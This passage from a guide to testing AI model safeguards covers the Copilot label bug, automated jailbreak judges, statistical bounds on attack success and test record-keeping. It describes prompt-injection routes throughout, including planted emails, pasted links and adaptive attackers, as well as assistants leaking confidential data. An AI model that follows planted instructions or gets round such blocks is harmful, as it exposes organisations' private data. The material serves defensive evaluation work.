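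Both statements may well be true, but neither shows that the policy did its job. The customers' permissions still worked, so this was not a leak from one employee to another. But a customer who sets a label rule has asked Copilot not to process the email even for people who may read it. That block failed, even though the policies remained intact in the settings.

Once an assistant has read a confidential email, a hostile instruction elsewhere in the conversation could make it leak the contents. There is no evidence that this happened with Copilot, although Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether it had leaked any data from organisations. The phrase about emails a user had written may understate what Copilot read. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that messages in these folders presumably included whole threads,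 with other people's emails in them.

Redmond tested Copilot Chat by sending a message labelled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny", then asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content because it was marked as sensitive. By then, Microsoft's fix had reached Redmond's organisation.

This pass supports only a narrow conclusion. The post gives no date for the test, but it took place after the fix and by 18 February, since a version of the post still waiting for Microsoft's update of that date already describes it. The post also doesn't name a folder. The test probably covered Sent Items, where Outlook normally keeps a copy of a sent message, unless Copilot found another copy. Redmond reports no test of a draft. There was also no run of the same message before the fix to serve as a positive control.

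Copilot's reply doesn't show which layer withheld the email, either. Microsoft says blocked items may still appear among the citations, so a mention of the email is consistent with a working block, but also with a model that received the whole email and declined to repeat it. The test is decent evidence that one sent message was safe from disclosure in one answer after the repair, but it provides no evidence about drafts or about January.

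If a company had tested the rule on 22 January with a labelled email in the inbox, the test would have passed, because inboxes were unaffected, according to TechRadar. With a full set of controls, that result would have been valid for the inbox, and a thousand repetitions would have produced the same result. The administrator saw one rule for all mail, but the software evidently treated two folders differently.

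A pass on one route is therefore evidence about another only if the team knows that the same code handles both. For example, Bertram describes a setting that keeps labelled content away from Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook but leaves it available in Teams and Copilot Chat. A tester who tried only Word would correctly find that the block works there, but might wrongly assume that it also works in Teams and Copilot Chat.

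The case also shows a weakness in the example company's grid, which has a single row for "the user's mail folders". The team should split it into the inbox, Sent Items, Drafts, the archive and any shared mailbox, and plant a separate canary in each. Redmond thought Microsoft could easily have tested Sent Items, since confidential messages obviously end up there. The policy also covered Drafts, even though nobody else has received those messages.

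### Errors by the judge

Even with careful controls, a person, rule or model has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. For Blocks A and B, this mostly means finding a unique marker or a message. Block C is harder because the judge must recognise a salary that the assistant has expressed as a ratio, a monthly payment or a hint.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much the choice of judge affects results. They ran two attacks on two small open models from Meta, using 520 harmful requests, and gave the 2,080 responses to eight automated judges. One judge looked for refusal phrases, three were classifiers, and four were prompts that asked GPT-4o for a verdict. For one of the attacks, the first author also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand, under a guideline fixed before the labelling began, and found 48 successes. Four of the judges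 compare with those labels as follows:

| Judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | Other responses wrongly counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

OpenAI's classifier counted 58 successes and the human counted 48, but only 13 responses were in both counts. The successes the classifier missed nearly offset the ones it counted wrongly, so a team that compared only the totals would have thought it fairly accurate.

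Many of these errors have an identifiable cause. The OpenAI classifier has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests. It also scores the response without the request, and it flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. A GPT-4o prompt that stated its criteria and asked for a yes or no matched the human labels most closely. Its agreement score was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

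The threshold can matter as much as the judge. One GPT-4o prompt rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successful attacks gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3% from the same judgments. A company could therefore make its block look more than three times as strong by raising the threshold after the test.

The choice of judge sometimes changed the conclusion. The HarmBench classifier rated the older Meta model as more vulnerable to one attack, OpenAI's classifier rated the newer one as more vulnerable, and the human labels showed little difference. But all eight judges rated the second attack, which alters the model's internals, as far more successful than the first. A mediocre judge may be good enough to detect a large difference, but not to rank two blocks that both stop nearly everything.

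The error rates do not apply to an office assistant, but they give a company a reason to measure its own judge. One person supplied the human labels, which Wan and colleagues treat as a reference point rather than the truth. The models were small and old, and GPT-4o was the only language model used as a judge. The judges assessed harmful text and did not have to read a tool log or recognise a salary.

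The disagreements also suggest which responses a person should review. At least one judge flagged 122 of the 1,040 responses, and those 122 must include at least 45 of the 48 human-labelled successes, because Llama Guard alone missed only three. A person could therefore have seen nearly every success by reading about an eighth of the responses. For Block C, the example company can run two or three different judges and have the HR manager decide every case that any of them flags. It should also check a random sample of the rest, in case all the judges miss the same successes.

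First the company has to write down what counts as a successful attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to specify whether they mean a response that doesn't refuse, a policy violation, useful help or a completed task. None of these quite fits Block C, where an attack succeeds if the answer includes the real salary, even after an initial refusal. An invented salary may cause other problems, but it isn't a leak. The judge therefore needs the true figure from the canary record to compare with the one in the answer.

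A canary marker counts as proof of a leak only if the tester did not supply it. If the tester types an invented employee's name into the question, the assistant may repeat the name while saying it found nothing about that person, and a simple text search will wrongly report a leak.

Some cases will stay unclear, perhaps because a log is incomplete. The MMSkillRisk benchmark scores an unresolved judgment as zero when counting successful attacks, but under its definitions that zero should not be read as a confirmed finding. A company should report unresolved cases separately, because otherwise missing logs will make the block look more effective.

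### Whether any block can be proved

Security specialists disagree about which blocks deserve this much testing. One side favors limits outside the model. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, argues that designers should rely mainly on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. Methods that make injection harder are still worthwhile, but buyers should distrust any product that promises to stop it. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use of a language model. Willison also endorses sandboxing agents at risk of attack, restricting their network connections and monitoring them.

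One reason for this preference is that it is easier to prove that a check in code works than that a model will always refuse. A model may refuse a thousand attacks and still fail on the next wording, and no list of wordings is complete. A check in the mail tool compares an address with a list. Testers can write down the ways an address reaches the tool, and an engineer can read the code to see whether they missed any.

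One objection is that code outside the model fails too. Copilot's label policy was supposed to be such a limit, and getting past it took no clever phrasing. In *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot* (Banerjee, 2026), a customer asked what the error meant for Microsoft's data protection. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum, answered that nothing can protect data from a supplier's code changes, intentional or not. He considers this inherent in software that a supplier runs for many customers at once. Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon's cloud business, likewise told The Stack that a customer's security is only as strong as the provider's latest update.

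This reply is correct about what a test can certify, but flaws in the two kinds of block are not equally easy to find and fix. The Copilot error affected two identifiable folders. Testing one labelled message in each, with the right controls, would very probably have exposed it, and a code change could remove it. A weakness in a model's refusals is harder to locate. Testers may miss it after thousands of attempts, and retraining may reduce it without removing it. A company is therefore right to prefer a limit outside the model, provided that it tests the limit on every route and doesn't assume that deterministic software is correct, since software with a bug will make the same wrong decision every time.

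It also matters who can inspect the limit. The example company owns its mail tool, so it can read the code, test each version and decide when to install a new one. A Copilot customer can do none of this for the label rule. It has to test the rule from the outside, after changes it may not know about.

Michev suggests that worried customers consider supplying their own encryption keys. That gives a customer more control, but if the service can still use the key to read mail on a user's behalf, it can pass the wrong email to the assistant. Bertram describes a stricter option, Double Key Encryption, in which the customer keeps one of two keys and Microsoft cannot decrypt the content alone. Copilot then could not summarise the content even if there were an error in the label rule. However, the customer has to run a key service and cannot use Copilot with those files at all.

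Strict limits on actions can also block legitimate work. David C approvingly cites a rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an assistant that has read a supplier's email may do only what the supplier could do. This would stop the planted email from misusing the mail tool, but it would also block one of the company's benign controls, the buyer's original request to find the supplier's delivery dates and email them to the warehouse. The company would need a way around this, such as having the buyer approve the exact message.

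Block C cannot be made equally firm, because no fixed rule recognises every way of expressing a salary. If the company can accept an occasional leak, it can measure how often the filter misses and decide whether that is good enough. Otherwise, it is safer to find the old budget spreadsheets and forwarded offer letters and remove the assistant's access to them, so that protecting them no longer depends on the filter recognising a salary.

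## How many trials, and what the number means

Block C, the example company's salary filter, always gives the same result for the same text. But the model's wording is partly random, so the filter seldom gets the same answer twice. A request for the canary salary might produce "€61,500 a year" on one try, which the filter stops, and "a little over five thousand a month" on the next, which it misses. One failed attack shows only that the filter stopped one answer. To find out how often an attack would get through, the team has to repeat the test and work out what it can conclude from the count.

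### The bound after no successes

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising an unbroken run of failures becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a run has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

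This is the upper bound at 95% confidence. If the true success rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than one in twenty. The probability that the true rate lies below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read of an operation with no complications so far, for use in series of more than 30 patients.

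| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A single failed attempt is compatible with an attack that works 95% of the time. For Block C, 60 failed attempts with no successes are still compatible with a success rate of nearly 5%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes. These figures are upper bounds at 95% confidence.

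Only valid trials count towards n. If the model refused to answer in 100 of 300 attempts, the filter had no salary to catch in those, so its bound comes from the other 200 and is 1.5% rather than 1.0%.

The rule of three also applies only when no attack has succeeded. With one success in 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and with two, to about 2.1%, but the team needs a statistics program or a table to find those values. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* counts this as a shortcoming, because people comparing two options may use the rule for one and a different method for the other.

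### What persistence does

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. So even after 300 trials of Block C without a leak, the company cannot rule out that an employee who made 100 attempts in an afternoon would probably obtain a salary figure. With 3,000 leak-free trials, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 0.1%, and the same employee's chance is at most about 10%.

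The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made an early measurement of this effect. CAISI's *Technical Blog* from January 2025 describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers planted instructions for five malicious tasks, such as emailing out a login code or running a hostile program. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts.

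Those rates are very high by today's standards, but the gap between them still shows that the tasks varied in difficulty. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough. The average reached only 80% because some tasks resisted repeated attacks. CAISI therefore advises testers to look at each task separately as well as at the average, and to consider how much harm each task would do.

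AI developers now publish figures by number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, uses a benchmark of indirect prompt injection that the security firm Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers. Its 1,130 attacks came from a red-teaming competition with 28 scenarios. For earlier models, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives results for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. The last column of the table below applies the formula above to the single-attempt rate.

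| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

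The rows come from different tests, so they don't show how the models rank overall. In each row, though, repeated attempts helped the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts. The likely reason, as in the CAISI tests, is that some targets give way easily and others hardly ever, so further attempts are mostly spent on the hard ones. The formula therefore overestimates the success of an attacker who keeps repeating the same attack against a target chosen at random. It can underestimate the success of one who learns from each failure or knows which target is weak.

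A company reading such figures has to check what each one counts. VentureBeat contrasts two results. In the first, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against an Anthropic model in 129 browser environments. The second is a score of 0.963 that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5, which measures robustness against known attacks on one surface, and higher is better. Subtracting this score from 1 does not make it comparable to the first result.

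### Repeating an attack is not the same as trying another

The bound assumes independent trials, and testers break that assumption whenever they repeat an attack. Suppose the team reaches its 300 trials of Block C by running 30 attacks ten times each. If an attack fails once because the filter detects that type of wording, it will probably fail the next nine times for the same reason. The repeats give some information, because the model's answer varies, but less than new attacks would.

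A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how much less. It uses the correlation ρ between two runs of the same attack, which is 0 if the outcome of one provides no information about the other and 1 if they always agree. With m runs of each attack, the effective number of trials is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 trials are then equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the bound is about 5.3% instead of 1.0%. Repeating the same 30 attacks more times barely helps, because the effective number of trials always stays below 30 / 0.5 = 60.

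The weak point of this calculation is ρ, which the team cannot estimate from 300 failures because the outcomes don't vary. It can estimate ρ by running the same attacks against a more lenient filter, so that some succeed, and checking how often repeats agree. That value may not hold exactly under the stricter filter, and the correction is only approximate when successes are very rare. If in doubt, the team can report both extremes, 1.0% if all 300 trials are treated as independent and 9.5% if each attack counts as one trial.

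In one test reported in the Opus 5 card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800, all in a single scenario. The attack worked about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the other 13, so the average doesn't match the success rate in any scenario.

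In the other test, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each, once Anthropic had turned on its strongest safeguards. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.23%. Counting each scenario only once raises the bound to 2.3%. Anthropic publishes the number of attempts and the number of scenarios, so readers can calculate both bounds. The example company should likewise report how many attempts it made and how many attack types they covered.

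### Successes that the judge misses

Automated judges can miss successful attacks, often in systematic ways, so "0 of 300" means only that the judge found no leaks. If the judge for Block C detects 80% of real leaks (its sensitivity) and raises no false alarms, the rate of detected leaks is 0.8 times the true rate. The team therefore divides the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 1.0% to about 1.24%.

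The judge's sensitivity is also an estimate. If the HR manager labelled 50 known leaks and the judge caught 40, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 69%, which would raise the bound to about 1.4%. But using the cautious end of both estimates makes the result more cautious than a 95% bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this compounded pessimism as a second shortcoming of the rule of three.

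The same thing happens when a team averages bounds. Suppose it ran 100 independent trials on each of three attack types, and none succeeded. The bound for each type is 3%, so the average is also 3%. But if attackers use the three types equally often, the combined 300 trials support a bound of 1% on the overall success rate. The 3% bound is the right one for an attacker who can pick whichever type works best.

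Dividing by the sensitivity works only if the judge misses leaks more or less at random. A judge that never recognises a monthly payment as a salary has a sensitivity of zero for monthly payments, so no number of trials with that judge can show how often the assistant leaks them.

With both corrections, for a correlation of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 80%, the bound from 300 clean trials is about 6.7%.

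### Attacks that nobody sampled

These corrections still assume that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. A pollster can justify a similar assumption by drawing names at random from a list of voters, but a tester has no list of future attacks to draw from. Even ten thousand failed attempts to get past the block with library prompts give a tight bound only for library prompts.

The strongest attack already in CAISI's test suite succeeded 11% of the time against an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red teamers from the US and UK institutes then developed new attacks for that model using some of the tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. More trials of the old attacks would have made the 11% estimate more precise, but would not have shown how often a new attack could succeed.

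A good score can also leave out a whole route of attack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every injection test it includes, but also that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their prompts. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that pasted text arrives inside the user's message, without the marking that identifies a web page or email fetched by a tool. At the example company, a buyer who pastes in suppliers' emails would open this route every day.

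The measured rate may also err in the other direction, overstating what most attackers would achieve. Anthropic notes that the automated attackers in its own tests practise on the same scenarios used for scoring and get many attempts at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know the system and risk detection each time they try. A company has no formula for working out which of the two errors is larger in its case.

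The team can, however, choose a unit it can sample. For accidental leaks, it can draw real questions at random from a pilot with staff, and the bound then applies to ordinary use with few reservations. For deliberate attacks, it can count attackers instead of attempts. If ten testers work separately on Block C, each making 100 attempts, and none extracts a salary from the assistant, the result is 0 of 10 and the upper bound is 26%. That is high for 1,000 attempts, but it is more useful because it applies to how often somebody of that skill and patience would succeed. Counting attackers also allows for each tester learning from earlier failures. However, real attackers may be more skilled than the ten testers.

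### Why Block B needs cases instead of repetitions

If Block B, the mail tool's address check, rejects an outside address once, it will reject that address every time, as long as the code, the list of company domains and the input stay the same. The correlation between repeats is 1, so 300 repeats give no more evidence than one trial.

The kind of input can vary, and the team can list most of the kinds. An address may be in the main recipient field or a copy field. It may belong to a company domain, an outside domain, a subdomain, or a lookalike domain, and it may be a mailing list with outside members. The request may name one recipient or mix permitted and forbidden ones, and the lookup of the domain list may fail. The team tests each kind and the combinations likely to interact, and an engineer checks the code for missed branches.

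If 24 such cases all pass, a reported bound of 12% would be wrong because the cases are not a random sample. The passes show that the check holds for this version only if the cases cover every way the code can decide. If one case fails, an attacker who finds it will succeed with it every time, so the success rate isn't 1 in 24.

Repetition still has some use for Block B. A check may depend on a server that is sometimes slow, or on a list that takes time to update, so the team should run a few cases repeatedly and under heavy load.

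Block A has an access rule like Block B's, but it also depends on labels that people apply by hand. The rule of three is close to ideal for checking those labels. The HR manager can draw 300 pay letters at random from, say, 10,000 exported ones. If all 300 have the Restricted label, the share without it is at most about 1% at 95% confidence, so about 100 of the 10,000 letters could still lack the label.

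### Setting a threshold

Whether a 1% bound is acceptable depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. That is surely right for an assistant that can transfer money. But 1% could be acceptable for one that might reveal a pay band, particularly if a stricter filter would interfere with ordinary work.

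That obstruction comes from false alarms, in which the filter withholds legitimate answers. Developers of large models face the same trade-off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced those models in June, warned that Fable's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified triggers, so the false-alarm rate was lower. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but the company still chose a wide safety margin that it knew would block some harmless uses.

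The Opus 5 card reports a similar trade-off in how models respond to computer security requests. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.0%, but Sonnet completed only 91.6% of legitimate requests, while Opus completed 99.8%. A buyer who compared only refusals of malicious requests would pick Sonnet, which failed on about one legitimate request in twelve.

For Block C, the company can put both costs into one sum for the year:

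total cost = A × p × H + L × f × c

A is the number of attacks the company expects, p the share that succeed, and H the harm of one success. L is the number of legitimate answers, f the share that the filter withholds, and c the cost of each one withheld. Suppose the company expects 200 attacks and a million legitimate answers a year. It estimates that a leaked salary would cost €5,000, mostly for legal advice and dealing with the complaint, and that each legitimate answer withheld wastes about €4 of someone's time. The figures below are invented and show the results for three settings of the filter.

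| Setting | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate answers withheld | Cost of leaks | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2% | 0.1% | €20,000 | €4,000 | €24,000 |
| Middle | 0.5% | 0.3% | €5,000 | €12,000 | €17,000 |
| Strict | 0.1% | 1.2% | €1,000 | €48,000 | €49,000 |

The middle setting is cheapest, so the company might set its threshold at 0.5%, or one expected leak a year. To support that figure, it would need about 600 independent, valid trials without a successful attack. If a leak cost €100,000 instead, the strict setting would be cheapest and the company would need about 3,000 such trials. People will argue most about the cost of a leak, and they should agree on it before the tests, while nobody knows which figure would let the filter pass.

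The company can use its best estimate of p to compare costs, and keep the upper bound for deciding whether it has enough evidence to release the filter. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a cautious bound in place of the best estimate can backfire. Suppose the team tried the middle setting only 60 times, without a success. The upper bound would be 4.9%, which would put the cost of leaks at almost €49,000 and the total at about €61,000. The strict setting would then look cheaper, and the company would accept 9,000 extra false alarms a year because it ran a short test. The paper recommends using whatever is already known about the likely rate, along with the full range of uncertainty.

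The team also needs a large sample of legitimate requests to estimate the false-alarm rate. The statistics are more reliable here because the team can draw these requests at random from the pilot. Even if the filter withholds none of 300 legitimate answers, the false-alarm rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 withheld answers a year.

The sum counts expected leaks across the whole company, so it doesn't show the risk from one persistent attacker. At the middle setting's 0.5% success rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 39% chance of getting at least one salary. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a success rate of about 0.05%, and the team would need more than 5,800 clean trials to support that claim. If the assistant instead locks the account and alerts the security team after ten blocked answers, a 0.5% success rate is low enough to meet the same 5% target,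 and about 600 clean trials would support it. The company then also has to test the lock, including whether an attacker can avoid it by spreading attempts over several accounts.

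## Recording a result so that others can check it

A result such as "no leaks in 300 trials" applies only to the system the team tested. Somebody who checks the result later, perhaps an auditor or an engineer repairing a block, needs to know which model, filter and search rules were running, what the testers typed, and how they decided that nothing had leaked. The testers will forget much of this within a month.

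### What a missing field can cost

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a platform on which one program attacks a language model and another defends it. They ran one attacker against several combinations of four defences and four target models, in runs of thirty rounds. The platform did not record which model was the target, so they worked it out afterwards from the log of a proxy, a program that all requests to the models passed through. For the period of each run, they looked for a model that had received almost exactly one request per round and that they could tell apart from the models used by the attacker, the defender and the judge.

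For two of the targets, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model, several runs with different defences recorded the same model. The evidence for the other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3, came from one run each. Shen and colleagues say this is because each faced only one defence, but their results include scores for the Gemini target against all four. A reader therefore can't be sure that the same model was used in all four runs. Shen and colleagues do not name the judge's model because no run file contains it.

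The results depended heavily on the target. With the weakest defence, no attack succeeded against the Gemini target, while 70% succeeded against the small Mistral model. Explaining this gap required the proxy's log.

Two smaller problems in the study also apply to a company's tests. The attacker learns from earlier rounds, and it started from a different state in the runs against GPT-4o, so those results are not fully comparable with the rest. A team that uses such a tool should save the tool's version and memory along with the assistant's settings. In three runs with GPT-4o, the attacker also beat the weakest defence in 20%, 0% and 20% of rounds. A record of only the second run would show no successful attacks, so a company has to record every run.

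### One record for Block A

The invented record below covers one account and one route, a question in the chat. The rows from the model through the other blocks and connectors are the configuration snapshot, which gives the exact versions and settings of every component at the time of the test.

| Field | Entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and route | Claim A, version 3: nobody outside HR can obtain anything from a Restricted document. Route: a question in the chat | Which claim the result supports, and how much of it |
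| Tester and time | A red-team member who did not build the search; 14 October 2026, 10:05 to 11:40 | Whether the tester was independent, and which log entries belong to the test |
| Account | Test buyer 2, never on the HR list, with ordinary permission to open the letter's folder | Whether ordinary permissions could have withheld the letter |
| Model | The vendor's exact version name; temperature 0.7; system prompt version 12, saved in full | Whether a different model or prompt could explain a different result |
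| Document search | Version 4.2; label rule on; index from 13 October; HR list from 06:00 on the day | Whether the search used current labels and the right list |
| Other blocks and connectors | Salary filter version 7, threshold 0.8; mail and document connectors on; address check on | Whether another block could have affected the result |
| Planted content | The labelled canary letter, with a raise of 4.37%; copy saved | What would count as a leak |
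| Input | An ordinary request for the invented employee's letter, saved word for word; ten attempts, each in a new chat | Whether somebody else can repeat the test, and whether the tester typed the marker |
| Retrieved documents | The published pay policy, in all ten attempts | What reached the model |
| Tool calls and arguments | None | Whether the assistant did anything besides answer |
| Enforcement point's decision | The letter matched the question ten times, and the label rule removed it ten times | Whether the attempts reached Block A |
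| Control runs | Rule off: the search returned the letter in 10 of 10 attempts, and 8 draft answers quoted the raise. Rule on again: the search removed it in 10 of 10. The HR account got the letter | Whether the block made the difference |
| Judge | A script that looks for the letter's title and text in the passages and answers; a second tester read all 30 of the buyer's answers | Who or what decided, and by which rule |
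| Verdict | Passed on this route | What the team concluded, and whether the evidence supports it |
| Evidence | Location of the logs, who may open them, and the deletion date | Whether the rest of the record is true |

The ten attempts repeat a single question, and the record makes that plain, so nobody can later present them as ten different attacks.

The settings that matter most depend on the block. Block A's label rule acts before the model receives anything, so the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, should not change the result. For Block C, the temperature, the model version and the filter's threshold can all change the share of salaries that get through. The team saves the whole snapshot for every test because it may not know in advance which setting will matter. It also has the test program read the settings from the running system, because settings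 copied from the plan may differ from those in use.

A company that rents its model can't save everything needed to repeat a test. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* warns that vendors change many closed models, and the safety layers around them, without announcing it, so a model with the same version name may behave differently in March and in May. Recording the exact time of the test helps narrow down which model and safety layers were running. The saved passages and answers let a reader check the verdict even if nobody can reproduce the run.

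### What published guides ask testers to keep

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide has testers record what they did so that the team can write its report and repeat an attack after a repair. Testers keep every log that an automated tool produces. When they work by hand, they can send their requests through a proxy that saves each one. After a successful attack, they also take screenshots of the answer and collect evidence of how far the damage extends. This is sensible for finding and fixing faults, but a company that wants to show that a block holds needs equally good evidence about failed attacks. For those, the guide's manual method might save only the text that the tester sent.

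The survey's list is closer to what Block A needs. It includes the identifiers of retrieved documents, the arguments of tool calls, policy decisions, detector scores and human approvals. These fields let a reader trace a request to the component that stopped it. The list is for monitoring a live system, though, so it includes only a hash of each prompt, a short fingerprint computed from the text. A reader can use hashes to confirm that two prompts are identical but can't recover the prompts to rerun the test. For published evaluations, the survey recommends reporting more, including the model's version and sampling settings, the prompt templates and the detector thresholds.

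Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, focuses more on how an organisation uses the results than on individual fields. Zhou proposes linking each result to a model configuration, a prompt template and a deployment environment, and having different people develop and validate the feature. The organisation would also decide in advance which results block a release, lead to further review or start an incident response. Zhou draws on experience with an assistant in clinical research software, but does not compare organisations that keep such records with those that don't.

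Together, the three lists cover most of the table above. None includes a run with the block off, so a company that followed them would have no evidence that an attack could have worked without the block.

### Verdicts beyond pass and fail

Shen and colleagues record how each round ended, so that they don't credit the defence with the model's own refusals. They use four outcomes: the defence refused the input, the defence changed the answer, the model refused by itself, or the attack succeeded. In one thirty-round run on the ACEA platform, a deliberately minimal defence scored 100% because no attack obtained anything from the target, but the model had refused all thirty requests unaided. The defence scored zero when they counted only the rounds in which it had acted.

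The example company uses five verdicts. The first four apply to a test on one route, and the last applies to a whole claim.

| Verdict | Example from Block A | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The label rule removed the letter, and the controls worked | Satisfied, for this route |
| Failed | The assistant summarised the letter from a pasted link | Other than satisfied |
| Not reached | The question never matched the letter, so the rule had nothing to remove | Other than satisfied |
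| Inconclusive | The answer contained nothing from the letter, but the search log for that hour is missing | Other than satisfied |
| Passed on some routes only | The chat passed, the pasted link failed, and nobody has tested shared mailboxes | Other than satisfied |

The last column uses the two findings in NIST's SP 800-53A, a guide to assessing security controls in US federal systems. "Satisfied" means that the evidence shows a fully acceptable result. "Other than satisfied" covers both possible faults in the control and cases where the assessor could not get enough information. These definitions come from the 2014 edition, which NIST replaced in 2022 (NIST, 2022). Nearly the same definitions appear in Ross and Pillitteri's *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified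 information* (2026).

With only one category besides "satisfied", a company cannot count a lost log as a pass. The single category is less helpful to the people who have to act, because a broken search rule needs an engineer and a missing log needs another test. NIST addresses this by asking assessors to name the parts of a control that failed or that they could not assess, and to describe how the control differs from what they expected. An organisation may also divide the category by severity. The company's more detailed verdicts therefore fit within NIST's two categories.

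A claim that passes on only some routes is like the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's example of a fence around three-quarters of a perimeter. An assessor can truthfully report that the fence exists, but the site is still open. Block A's overall verdict should therefore come with a list of every route, including untested ones. The Japan AI Safety Institute also asks teams to report high-risk attacks they planned but decided not to run.

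An attack can miss its target and still disclose something else. Suppose a tester tries to get the labelled letter, and the assistant returns its unlabelled twin. Block A held, but the company still has a leak. ACEA's earlier scoring had no category for such cases, and the score for one thirty-round contest added up to only 27. Shen and colleagues now grade these rounds as partial and count the incidental disclosures separately. The example company records a verdict on Block A and opens a separate finding for the twin. It also checks that its verdicts add up to the number of attempts.

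### What an outside assessor may ask for

SP 800-53A is for US federal agencies. Ross and Pillitteri's procedures are for assessing outside organisations that handle certain government information, and the Canadian document serves the same purpose in Canada. Other companies can use the NIST documents voluntarily.

None of this is a compulsory form for test records. Ross and Pillitteri list what an assessor may examine, such as policies, settings and audit records, but warn readers not to treat everything on the list as a required document. They want evidence that supports an assurance case, which they define as a body of evidence organised into an argument that some claim about a system is true. The company's block claims and test records already have roughly this structure.

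An outside assessor may want to reuse the company's results instead of repeating the tests. According to NIST, this works best when the assessor can see what the testers tested, when and how. Results from a self-assessment should not replace a test that requires more independence. The record therefore states whether the tester helped to build the block, which an outsider could not tell from the tester's name alone.

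### From a failed test to an accepted risk

The pasted link revealed a failure that the company needs to fix. The test record contains the evidence, and a separate finding record tracks how people respond to the failure.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The assistant summarises a Restricted letter when a buyer pastes a link to it |
| Noticed by operators | No |
| Severity | Medium. The buyer could already open the file, but a hostile instruction elsewhere in the chat could make the assistant send the text to somebody else |
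| Owner | Search engineer |
| Immediate measure | Turn off link reading the same day |
| Permanent fix | Send pasted links through the document search by 30 November |
| Retest | The same attempt and controls, run by somebody other than the engineer |
| Remaining risk | The assistant can still read a Restricted file that is open in another app |
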